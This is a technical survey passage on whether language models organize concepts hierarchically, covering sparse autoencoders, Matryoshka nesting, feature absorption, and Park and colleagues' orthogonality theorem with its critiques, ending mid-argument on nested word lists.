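# Whether language models organize concepts in the hierarchy that nested dictionaries assume

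## Sparse autoencoders, nested dictionaries and what they assume about concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. In a Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, the parts come in blocks, which its designers intended to run from general concepts such as "animal" to specific ones such as "owl". The design is now widely used. Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 language models, applies it to models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). Readers may take the order of the blocks to be the order in which the model itself arranges concepts, which assumes several claims that could be true or false independently.

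### Activations, directions and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, the activation. A list of $d$ numbers is also a vector in a space of $d$ dimensions, and $d$ typically runs to the thousands. Most work on SAEs starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in this space. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

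$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $a_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, and $z_i$ is the degree to which the text involves that concept. Their example is a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. Its activation should be a sum of directions for tennis, for each of the two players, for an event in England, for a decisive victory and so on. There are far more concepts than dimensions ($M$ is much larger than $d$), so nobody can simply solve the equation for the $z_i$. Recovery becomes possible because only a few of the $z_i$ differ from zero for any one text.

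An SAE tries to find this decomposition without labels. It has two steps:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation into a list $f$ of strengths, one per latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. Each latent has a decoder vector, and together these vectors form the dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' decoder vectors, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus a constant. Training lowers the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ while keeping the number of active latents small, through either a penalty on their total strength or a fixed limit on their number. The SAEs discussed below have 65,536 latents, of which between 20 and 320 are active on an average token.

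A latent is a unit of the SAE. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses "feature" to mean a concept that the language model represents. A latent may or may not match a feature.

### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a small SAE has a latent that is active whenever the text mentions an animal. In a larger SAE for the same layer, separate latents for birds, fish and insects may replace it, and in a still larger one, latents for owls, gulls and hens may replace the bird latent. This is called feature splitting. Each new latent is interpretable by itself, but no single latent marks animals any more, and the animal direction remains only as a component of the specific latents' decoder vectors.

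Feature absorption is harder to notice. The animal latent still looks like an animal latent, but it doesn't activate on birds because the bird latent has taken over its role there. Chanin and colleagues, who coined the term, found a case in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One latent was active on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's vector contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that component, switching the latent off no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. So the model did represent the fact that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had put that information in the "short" latent instead of the "starts with S" latent.

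The sparsity pressure produces this, and a short calculation, adapted from their proof, makes it plain. Let $a$ be the animal vector and $r$ the refinement vector that turns it into the bird vector, both of length one and at right angles to each other. Animals other than birds give the activation $a$, and birds give $a + r$. An SAE without absorption has an animal latent with decoder vector $a$ and a bird latent with decoder vector $r$, and both are active on birds. Now move a share $\delta$ of the animal part across, so that the bird latent's decoder vector becomes $r + \delta a$ and the animal latent's strength on birds falls to $1-\delta$. The reconstruction of a bird is

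$$(1-\delta)\,a + (r + \delta a) = a + r,$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. But the average total strength, which the penalty charges for, is

$$p_{\text{bird}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{other animal}},$$

and this falls as $\delta$ rises. In the toy experiment that Chanin and colleagues ran, the parent occurred in 25 percent of inputs and the child in 5 percent, which puts the cost at 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. At $\delta = 1$ the animal latent is silent on every bird. Fixing all decoder vectors at length one does not remove the incentive, since the strength on birds then drops from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1. With owls as a third level, one active latent can do the work of three.

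Reconstruction error alone cannot determine which of these dictionaries is right. Peng and colleagues prove that the right sparse dictionary is unique among comparably efficient ones, provided that every combination of concepts appears somewhere in the data. Hierarchical concepts don't meet this condition. If every bird is an animal, for example, "bird but not animal" never appears. The proof therefore doesn't apply to them, and an ordinary SAE could learn the wrong dictionary.

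### The Matryoshka objective

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop large dictionaries from losing their general latents to splitting and absorption. They aimed for a single SAE that could contain both an owl latent and an animal latent that still fires on all animals, including owls.

They changed only the training objective. The latents have a fixed numbering, and a prefix is the first $m$ of them. Training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors of several nested prefixes:

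$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and the last term, a standard addition, keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. For Gemma-2-2B, the prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, so the first 2,048 latents count in all five error terms and those in the last block count in only one.

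In the bird example, if the animal latent is in the first block and the bird latent is in the last, four of the five terms have to reconstruct birds without a bird latent. In each of those terms, the squared error is 1 if the animal latent is active at full strength and 2 if it is silent, so absorption increases the error. Once the animal latent is active on birds, the bird latent has only $r$ left to contribute. Nesting doesn't discourage absorption if the two latents are in the same block, because every prefix then contains both or neither. In separate early work, Nabeshima drew the prefix lengths at random, and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) suggested in the post *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* that random lengths may prevent absorption inside a block.

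The nested objective greatly reduces absorption. With 40 latents active on average, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for a comparable SAE without nesting. Reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70 percent of the variance in the activations instead of 72. However, their absorption test uses first letters. "Short" falls under "starts with S" because of its spelling, so the result does not show whether nesting also prevents absorption between concepts related by meaning, such as animals and birds.

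### Four claims in one word

"Concepts are hierarchical" can mean any of the following.

1. Additivity: a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement vector.
2. Activation implication: whenever the child is present, the parent is present too.
3. Tree shape: each concept has at most one parent.
4. Order: general concepts come before specific ones in the dictionary.

Any vector equals any other vector plus the difference between them, so additivity alone doesn't constrain how concepts are represented. It becomes a substantive claim if the same animal vector serves for birds, fish and insects, or if the refinement vector obeys a rule, such as being orthogonal to the parent's vector. The Matryoshka objective requires much less. If a latent's decoder vector $d$ has length one and $d \cdot x$ is positive, the latent can reduce the squared error on an activation $x$ by up to $(d \cdot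 x)^2$. An early latent is therefore useful on birds if its vector overlaps somewhat with typical bird activations, whether or not that vector is a component that all animals share.

Most researchers looking for parent and child latents test for activation implication, meaning that the parent is active whenever the child is. The absorption argument also assumes it, since an animal latent that is inactive on birds has a gap only if birds count as animals in the model too. The Matryoshka objective does not enforce it, because the bird latent can be active when the animal latent is not. Implication is also not enough to make one concept a kind of another. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports a latent for times of day and weekdays that was weakly active whenever a second latent, for words like "Republican" and "Democrat", was active. The activation test alone would therefore classify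 political parties as a kind of time. Latents that are active on a fifth of all tokens are a larger problem, because they pass as parents of almost everything. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately requires that the parent be the more abstract concept and that it be active when the child is.

The Matryoshka objective does not require concepts to form a tree. An owl is both a bird and a predator, and a hierarchy that records both facts is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which a concept may have several parents but no chain of parents leads back to its start. A tree is the special case in which each concept has at most one parent. Grandien and colleagues define concept hierarchies as DAGs for this reason. The Matryoshka loss puts latents into blocks and contains no term that ties one latent to another,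 so an owl latent can build on both a bird latent and a predator latent. Bussmann and colleagues published tree diagrams, but they drew them afterwards by matching latents across SAEs of different sizes. The matches often formed a DAG, and the researchers kept only the closest parent of each latent to make the diagrams readable.

The objective guarantees less about the order of latents than the description "general to specific" suggests. With fixed prefixes, swapping two latents within a block doesn't change the loss, so at most the blocks have an order. The loss also measures squared error, not generality. General concepts will fill the early blocks if they reduce the error there the most, which depends on how often a concept occurs and how large its contribution to the activation is. *HiPACE* (2026) needs an extra assumption to guarantee that a parent comes first, even for an idealized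 hierarchy and a first block of one latent.

So the objective can work as intended even if concepts don't form a tree, provided that parents overlap with their children and reduce error more than their children do.

Other architectures build in stronger assumptions. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small SAE to each general latent and run it only when that latent is active. "Corgi" is then the "dog" vector plus a vector for "corgi, given dog", so the design assumes additivity, implication and a single parent. Cao and colleagues likewise give each latent one parent and set it to zero when the parent is inactive. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train a series of SAEs of growing size and assign latents in each one to parents in the next smaller one, leaving out the 20%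 with the weakest match. Their loss pulls each parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's contributions. The children therefore replace the parent, whereas in Muchane and colleagues' design they refine it, so the two "hierarchical" designs relate parent and child vectors differently. Only Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, learn from the data whether a latent has no parent, one or several.

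### World, model and dictionary

Owls are birds regardless of what any network computes. Databases such as WordNet, which links English words by "is a kind of" relations, record this hierarchy in the world. The model may or may not have a matching hierarchy. If it does, activations for owl texts would contain a bird component, and later layers would use it. The dictionary has its own structure, which consists of which latents exist, what their decoder vectors are and which latents are active together.

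Researchers often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another. Bussmann and colleagues motivate nesting by the "inherent hierarchical structure of real-world features", a phrase that attributes the world's structure to the model's features. Synthetic tests have a related limit, because their activations don't come from a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from a forest of concepts in which "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" only when "animal" is. An SAE that recovers this forest can find a hierarchy built into the data, but that doesn't show that language models have one.

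Feature splitting is weaker evidence than Luo and colleagues suggest when they call it "direct evidence of the underlying hierarchy represented in the model". A larger dictionary would also divide a group of similar activations that had no hierarchy, and the sparsity pressure favors specific latents in any case. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. In some cases, a parent concept faded as the dictionary grew and then came back at the largest sizes, even though the embedding model stayed the same. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that sparsity also affects the result, since the same kind of SAE can look flat or hierarchical depending on how many latents are active at a time.

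Dictionaries are not arbitrary, however. In the same experiments, about 70 percent of the features in SAEs with some 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, which would be surprising if nothing in the model constrained them. A broken hierarchy among latents also does not show that the model lacks one. In the "short" example, the dictionary violated activation implication although the model had the information. Studying the model's own organization requires vectors that no sparsity penalty has shaped. These include the unembedding vectors for vocabulary tokens, which the model uses to score possible next tokens, and vectors from simple classifiers trained on labelled activations.

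## How a category and its subcategories relate as vectors

Unembedding vectors allow an exact argument about how the vectors of a category and its subcategories should relate. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) started from the requirement that adding an "animal" vector to an activation should make the next word more likely to be an animal without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. From this they derived which vectors must be at right angles, then tested the prediction on more than 900 concepts.

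### From next-word probabilities to angles

After its last layer, a language model has an activation $\lambda$ for the text $x$. It compares $\lambda$ with the unembedding vector $\gamma_y$ of every token $y$ in its vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma_{y'})}.$$

The dot product $\lambda \cdot \gamma_y$ is the token's logit. The denominator is the same for all tokens, so the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits.

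This formula leaves the angles between vectors open. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and any vector $\gamma_0$, and replace the vectors by

$$g_y = A(\gamma_y - \gamma_0), \qquad \ell = (A^{-1})^{\top}\lambda.$$

The new logit is $\ell \cdot g_y = \lambda \cdot \gamma_y - \lambda \cdot \gamma_0$. The subtracted term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the model's behavior doesn't change. But the angles between vectors do change, so whether two concept vectors are orthogonal depends on the choice of $A$.

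Park and colleagues choose the inner product based on what concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other, as with the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Park, Choe and Veitch, introduced the causal inner product, which is zero for the vectors of causally separable concepts (summarized in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025)). This choice also gives a concept the same vector among activations as among unembeddings. In their conference slides, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the step from "He is the" to "She is the", which matches the step from the token "king" to the token "queen".

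Nobody can list all causally separable concepts, so Park and colleagues estimate $A$ by whitening:

$$g_y = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma_y - \bar\gamma),$$

where $\bar\gamma$ and $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ are the mean and covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Whitened token vectors are centered on zero and vary equally in every direction. The point of the adjustment, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, is that correlations in the data can otherwise distort the angles between concepts that are in fact independent.

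### Steering toward animals

Park and colleagues give each property $w$ a set $Y(w)$ of tokens that have it. "Dog", "cats" and "Tiger" belong to $Y(\text{mammal})$. A property $z$ is subordinate to $w$ if $Y(z)$ is contained in $Y(w)$, so "mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every mammal token is also an animal token. Because the theory assumes this containment for tokens, it can't serve as evidence for activation implication, which is the corresponding claim about latents.

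A contrast between two concepts can also be subordinate to a category, as the contrast between dog and cat is to "mammal", because both animals are mammals. The contrast between dog and eagle is not subordinate to the one between bird and mammal, because dog falls under one side of that contrast and eagle under the other.

The 2024 paper required only that a concept's vector not change causally separable concepts. This requirement is too weak for a hierarchy. For example, a vector that made animals more likely, but mammals much more so than birds, would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". Park and colleagues therefore also require that steering toward a concept not change any subordinate concept.

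Their Theorem 4 follows almost at once. Let $u$ be a vector of length one in the animal direction. Adding $\alpha u$ to the activation changes the log-odds of "dog" against "eagle" by $\alpha\,u \cdot (g_{\text{dog}} - g_{\text{eagle}})$. Both are animals, so the change must be zero, and the two tokens have the same dot product with $u$. The same reasoning applies to any two animal tokens, and also to any two tokens that are not animals, such as "car" and "flower". With a suitable origin $\gamma_0$,

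$$u \cdot g_y = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } y \in Y(\text{animal}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad b > 0.$$

"Cat" is then exactly as much an animal as "dog" is. Park and colleagues expect training to produce this only approximately, with dot products that scatter around $b$ and 0 by amounts small compared with $b$.

The constant $b$ also sets the length of the category's vector, $v_{\text{animal}} = b\,u$. Adding two vectors requires their lengths, because directions alone don't determine the proportions of the sum. The dot product of $v_{\text{animal}}$ with every animal token is $b^2$, the vector's squared length.

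### Hierarchical orthogonality

Theorem 8 has four parts, here with animals as the example:

- (a) $v_{\text{animal}} \perp v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}$
- (b) $v_{\text{animal}} \perp v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{mammal}}$
- (c) $v_{\text{animal}} - v_{\text{plant}} \perp v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{mammal}}$
- (d) $v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}} \perp v_{\text{dog}} - v_{\text{mammal}}$

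Part (a) is hierarchical orthogonality, and its proof starts from the refinement vector $r = v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}$. By Theorem 4, adding $r$ to an activation changes the logit of a mammal by $\|v_{\text{mammal}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{animal}}\|^2$, the logit of any other animal by $-\|v_{\text{animal}}\|^2$, and the logit of a non-animal by nothing. Odds among mammals stay the same, and so do odds among the other animals, but mammals gain on other animals. So $r$ is the vector of the contrast "mammal against other animal". Both sides of this contrast consist of animals, which makes it subordinate to "animal", and steering toward "animal" must leave it unchanged. Under the causal inner product the vector that changes a contrast also measures it, so the effect of $v_{\text{animal}}$ on the contrast is the dot product of the two vectors. Hence

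$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

The choice of inner product matters in the last step. Theorem 4 relates concept vectors to token vectors but doesn't by itself determine the angle between two concept vectors.

Subtracting (a) for mammals from (a) for birds gives (b). Steering toward plants must also leave the odds of bird against mammal unchanged, since neither is a plant, and subtracting that condition from (b) gives (c). Part (d) follows from Pythagoras' theorem, which turns (a) into $\|v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}\|^2 = \|v_{\text{mammal}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{animal}}\|^2$. Together with the corresponding equations for "mammal" and "dog" and for "animal" and "dog", this shows that the squared lengths of the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and from "mammal" to "dog" add up to the squared length of the step from "animal" to "dog". This happens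 only if the first two steps are at right angles, which is (d).

### Parents and children are not orthogonal

Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let

$$v_{\text{animal}} = (2, 0), \qquad v_{\text{mammal}} = (2, 1).$$

The refinement vector is $(0,1)$, and its dot product with $(2,0)$ is zero, as (a) requires. But the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" have a dot product of 4 and lengths of 2 and $\sqrt5$, so their cosine is $4/(2\sqrt5) \approx 0.89$ and the angle between them is about 27 degrees.

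Theorem 4 also determines where tokens lie. "Dog" must have a dot product of 4 with the animal vector and 5 with the mammal vector, which puts it at $(2,1)$. "Eagle" must have 4 and 0 and is at $(2,-4)$. "Car" must have 0 and 0 and is at the origin. The logits then change as follows when one adds each vector to the activation:

| Token | Adding animal (2, 0) | Adding refinement (0, 1) | Adding mammal (2, 1) |
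|---|---|---|---|
| dog (2, 1) | +4 | +1 | +5 |
| eagle (2, −4) | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| car (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector multiplies the odds of "dog" against "car" by $e^4$, about 55, and does the same for "eagle", so the odds of "dog" against "eagle" don't change. Adding the refinement vector multiplies the odds of "dog" against "eagle" by $e^5$, about 148. It also lowers the odds of "eagle" against "car", which the mammal vector does not do, so a refinement vector is not simply a purer version of the child's vector.

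In general, (a) implies that the cosine between parent and child is the parent's length divided by the child's length, which is always above zero. The cosine is 0.89 if the refinement is half as long as the parent, as in the example, 0.71 if it is equally long, and 0.45 if it is twice as long. Cosines multiply along a chain, so a distant descendant can be nearly orthogonal to its ancestor, but a direct child is nearly orthogonal to its parent only if its refinement vector is many times longer than the parent's vector.

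The summary "parents and children are orthogonal" is therefore wrong. Park and colleagues write that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" are "strongly co-linear". The mistake is easy to make because they also write, in a figure caption, that hierarchically related concepts live in orthogonal subspaces, and talk slides by Choe and colleagues have the heading "Hierarchical relations are represented as orthogonality". The caption's examples are two contrasts, plant against animal and mammal against bird, and part (c) does apply to those.

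Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turned the result into a condition on whole dictionaries. They call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if its vectors satisfy

$$D_i \cdot D_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever } \text{level}(i) \neq \text{level}(j),$$

with no condition on vectors from the same level. They present this as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues and write that parent and child concepts tend to span orthogonal subspaces. For the concept vectors it is false, since "animal" and "mammal" are on different levels and have a dot product of 4. It holds if one puts the refinement vector $(0,1)$ in the place of "mammal". The definition also covers pairs from separate branches, such as "plant" and "dog", which none of the four parts of Theorem 8 declares orthogonal.

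This difference affects how to interpret Costa and colleagues' synthetic test. The test uses 20 unit vectors in a two-level tree with 11 parents, three of which have three children each. Every child vector is orthogonal to every parent vector, so the child vectors can only be refinements. An SAE latent with the full vector, parent plus refinement, counts as a failure, although Park and colleagues assign that vector to the child concept. The test and the matching-pursuit SAE that Costa and colleagues designed for such structures thus cover one of two legitimate ways to represent the same hierarchy as vectors.

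Theorem 8 doesn't guarantee that siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors. Park and colleagues expect them to be similar because both contain the animal vector, but the two refinements may point in opposite directions. In the example above, Theorem 4 gives the bird vector as $(2,-4)$, which contains the animal vector $(2,0)$ but is orthogonal to the mammal vector $(2,1)$. If siblings are similar in a real model, that is an additional finding about the model.

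### Measurements on Gemma and LLaMA

Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet. For each entry they collected all words under any of its descendants, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, and kept entries with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They also tested the noun hierarchy on LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. Some WordNet concepts have several parents, but they used only one parent for each, so the tests can't show whether a concept stands in the same relation to all its parents.

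To estimate a concept's vector they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis. With $\mu_w$ and $C_w$ for the mean and covariance of the whitened vectors of the words in $Y(w)$,

$$u_w = \frac{C_w^{\dagger}\mu_w}{\|C_w^{\dagger}\mu_w\|}, \qquad v_w = (u_w \cdot \mu_w)\,u_w,$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, restate this as a search for the direction $u$ that maximizes $(u\cdot\mu_w)^2 / (u \cdot C_w u)$. Along such a direction the concept's words lie far from zero and close to one another, which is what Theorem 4 predicts for them. If the words scatter equally in all directions, the estimate is simply their mean. The vectors have 2,048 dimensions and a concept may have only 50 words, too few to determine a covariance matrix, so Park and colleagues stabilized it with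 a standard shrinkage method. They tried the plain mean as well and found that the words' dot products with it varied more.

Park and colleagues first tested whether such concept vectors exist. They estimated each vector from 70 percent of a concept's words and projected the remaining 30 percent onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for words with the property and 0 for others. For most noun concepts, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also averaged about 0. A parent vector that works for words it was not fitted to is evidence for the substantive part of additivity, that the same vector applies to many kinds of animal.

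They then computed how steering toward a parent contrast would affect a child contrast. Moving from "plant" toward "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average and changed those of reptiles against mammals by −0.06. Moving from "fluid" toward "solid" changed the parent log-odds by 9.83 and those between two kinds of solid by 0.38. For "scientist" toward "contestant", the changes were 14.42 and −0.15. These averages fit the theory well, but individual word pairs fit less well. Exact vectors would leave the odds unchanged for every pair of a mammal and a reptile. Instead, the changes in log-odds for these pairs had a standard deviation of 1.22, and a shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.4. Park and colleagues also fitted the vectors to all the words, including those in the test pairs. The test is a calculation on the unembedding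 matrix, not an observation of the model writing, because the change in log-odds is a dot product that doesn't depend on the text.

The direct test of part (a) is the cosine between a parent's vector and the refinement vector, computed for each concept. Park and colleagues plot these cosines and describe them as close to 0, without giving an average or a spread. The cosines stay close to 0 when the researchers estimate each vector from its own random 70 percent of the words. The same pattern holds for verbs in Gemma, for nouns in LLaMA-3, and for the successive refinements in part (d). For comparison, in a reply to the critical post *the geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language*, Park calculated a cosine of −0.68 between "sadness" and "joy minus sadness", where neither emotion falls under the other. Nava and Wyart repeated the test on Gemma-2B after removing words with several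 meanings from the vocabulary, and they describe the refinements as close to but not exactly orthogonal to the parent. There is disagreement about what the near-zero cosines prove, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls the result trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

Sibling vectors in Gemma were similar. Concepts closer together in WordNet generally had vectors with higher cosine similarity, and sibling vectors became nearly orthogonal when Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings.

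The orthogonality depends on whitening. When Park and colleagues only centered Gemma's unembedding vectors and kept the ordinary dot product, the cosines between parents and refinements were no longer close to 0. Additivity doesn't depend on whitening. Suppose undoing the whitening turns each vector $(p,q)$ from the earlier example into $(2p+q,\; p+2q)$. "Animal" becomes $(4,2)$, the refinement becomes $(1,2)$ and "mammal" becomes $(5,4)$. "Mammal" is still the sum of the other two, but the cosine between "animal" and the refinement rises from 0 to 0.8.

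### One parent latent and one refinement latent

Park and colleagues point out that separate SAE features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would have vectors that nearly coincide and may be hard to disentangle. A dictionary with $v_{\text{animal}}$, $v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}$ and $v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{animal}}$ would hold the same information in vectors that are easier to separate. By Theorem 4, its animal latent would be active at the same strength on all animals.

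This is the absorption-free dictionary from the earlier calculation, which assumed that the refinement vector was at right angles to the animal vector. Part (a) gives a reason that assumption might hold, but it doesn't remove the incentive for absorption.

The cosine between two decoder vectors can help show which arrangement an SAE has learned. In whitened coordinates, a latent that is active on mammals is a refinement if its cosine with the animal latent is near 0. If the cosine is 0.89, the mammal latent contains the whole animal vector. If it contains only half of the animal vector, its decoder vector is $(1,1)$ and the cosine is 0.71. A high cosine between a general and a specific latent may therefore be a sign of absorption, while a cosine of zero is compatible with a perfect hierarchy. Two unrelated concepts would also have a cosine of zero, so the cosine can't identify parents without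 evidence about when the latents are active.

The theorem also does not determine which latent would come first, because it fixes a refinement's direction relative to the parent but not its length. In the example, the bird refinement $(0,-4)$ is twice as long as the animal vector, so it would reduce the squared error on bird activations more than the animal latent would.

Muchane and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the theorem, built another part of the theory into their hierarchical SAE. Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as dog breeds, as a polytope, a solid shape with one corner for each alternative. The small SAE attached to the "dog" latent works in a low-dimensional subspace and can activate only one of its latents at a time, which corresponds to choosing one corner. Muchane and colleagues trained the hierarchical SAE on activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B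 and scored reconstructions by ordinary squared error, so they applied the theorem to a different layer and to unwhitened coordinates. The theorem's additive form can still hold there, but the proof does not guarantee right angles.

### Single tokens and the output layer

Under the theorem, any vectors that steer toward each concept without side effects must have these angles. The theorem doesn't prove that such vectors exist, but the measurements suggest that they do, approximately, for most of the WordNet concepts tested.

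Those concepts are sets of single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) objects that the method can't handle names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category of baseball players. A token also has the same unembedding vector in every sentence, so "crane" has one vector for both the bird and the machine. An activation can reflect which of the two a text is about, and SAE researchers want to know whether that representation is hierarchical.

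Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, have since questioned the idea of one fixed set of angles. Constant differences between logits do not guarantee constant probabilities, because a steering vector may also move probability to or from tokens outside the intended pairs. When they steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs such as "maintain" and "operate" toward "maintains" and "operates" after a text ending in "to build and", ordinary steering moved much of the probability to the unrelated token "to" along the way. Their remedy also uses a covariance of the unembedding vectors, but it weights each token by its current probability, so the adjustment changes with the text, whereas whitening uses the same one everywhere. They conclude that a flat geometry can't capture the semantic structure of the space. This problem affects the claim that causally separable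 concepts keep their probabilities. It does not affect the odds of mammal against bird, as far as Theorem 4 holds, because an equal rise in all animal logits cancels between any two animals.

Both papers study the model's last step, where the softmax connects vectors to words. Whitening by the unembedding vectors works only at that step, and Park and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question.

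## Whether the orthogonality is evidence of a learned hierarchy

Cosines near zero between parents and refinements are evidence of a learned hierarchy only if arbitrary categories don't produce them too. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that arbitrary categories do produce them. They ran Park and colleagues' code on categories that form no meaningful hierarchy, and on random vectors in place of trained ones, and got much the same plots. Park responded with new baselines, and Nava and Wyart later traced the pattern to how often words occur near each other in text.

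### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

The critique began with a blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, which used two sets of word lists from ChatGPT. One set sorted words under six emotions, with "mirth" and "bliss" under joy and "anguish" and "melancholy" under sadness. The other had five meaningless categories of about 100 words each, one of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

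The critics then repeated Park and colleagues' plots for mammals and animals, which show where words lie on the plane spanned by two category vectors. The nonsense categories showed the same right angles as the animal categories. In the emotion plot, joy words lay around zero on the sadness axis, where the critics had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites. For the longer version, Golechha and colleagues also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, as in a model before training, and the animal categories kept their right angles.

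They attribute the orthogonality to the number of dimensions, because nearly everything is orthogonal in a space with so many. The cosine between two independent random directions in $n$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening adds to the effect by spreading the token vectors as evenly as possible over all directions.

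This works for some parts of Theorem 8 (the four orthogonality relations derived in the previous section) and fails for others. Suppose the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" were independent random vectors of equal length. The animal vector would be nearly orthogonal to each of the other two and therefore to their difference, which is part (b). In part (a), however, the animal vector appears on both sides:

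$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) \approx 0 - \|v_{\text{animal}}\|^2.$$

The refinement vector is $\sqrt2$ times as long as the animal vector, so the cosine between them is about $-1/\sqrt2$, or −0.71. The same reasoning gives −0.5 for the successive refinements in part (d). So high dimension alone should produce strongly negative cosines in the test that Park and colleagues ran on WordNet.

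In a reply under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Park pointed out that the emotion plot contained no estimate of the joy vector. With both vectors estimated from the critics' own word lists, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and "joy minus sadness" was the −0.68 mentioned earlier. That is close to the −0.71 for two unrelated vectors, so the pair fails part (a), as it should when neither emotion is a kind of the other. Joy words also lie near zero on the sadness axis, which is consistent with the theory. Under Theorem 4, every word outside a category has a dot product of zero with the category's vector, whether the word is an opposite or unrelated.

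The critics also report Park's argument that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two vectors needn't point in opposite directions. They are still concerned about steering, because subtracting a sadness vector would not make a text joyful. In Park and colleagues' theory, the vector for doing that is the joy vector minus the sadness vector, which points from sadness to joy.

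### How nested word lists produce right angles

The nonsense categories need a different explanation, which is that they are nested, so every word in the smaller list is also in the larger one. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, $a$ to $f$, whose whitened vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. They invent a category "blegg" for $a$, $b$ and $c$ and a category "rube" for $d$, $e$ and $f$. Blegg has three subcategories of one token each, "lant" for $a$, "nant" for $b$ and "blip" for $c$.

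They write the blegg vector as the sum $a+b+c$, which doesn't satisfy part (a):

$$(a+b+c)\cdot\big(a-(a+b+c)\big) = 1 - 3 = -2.$$

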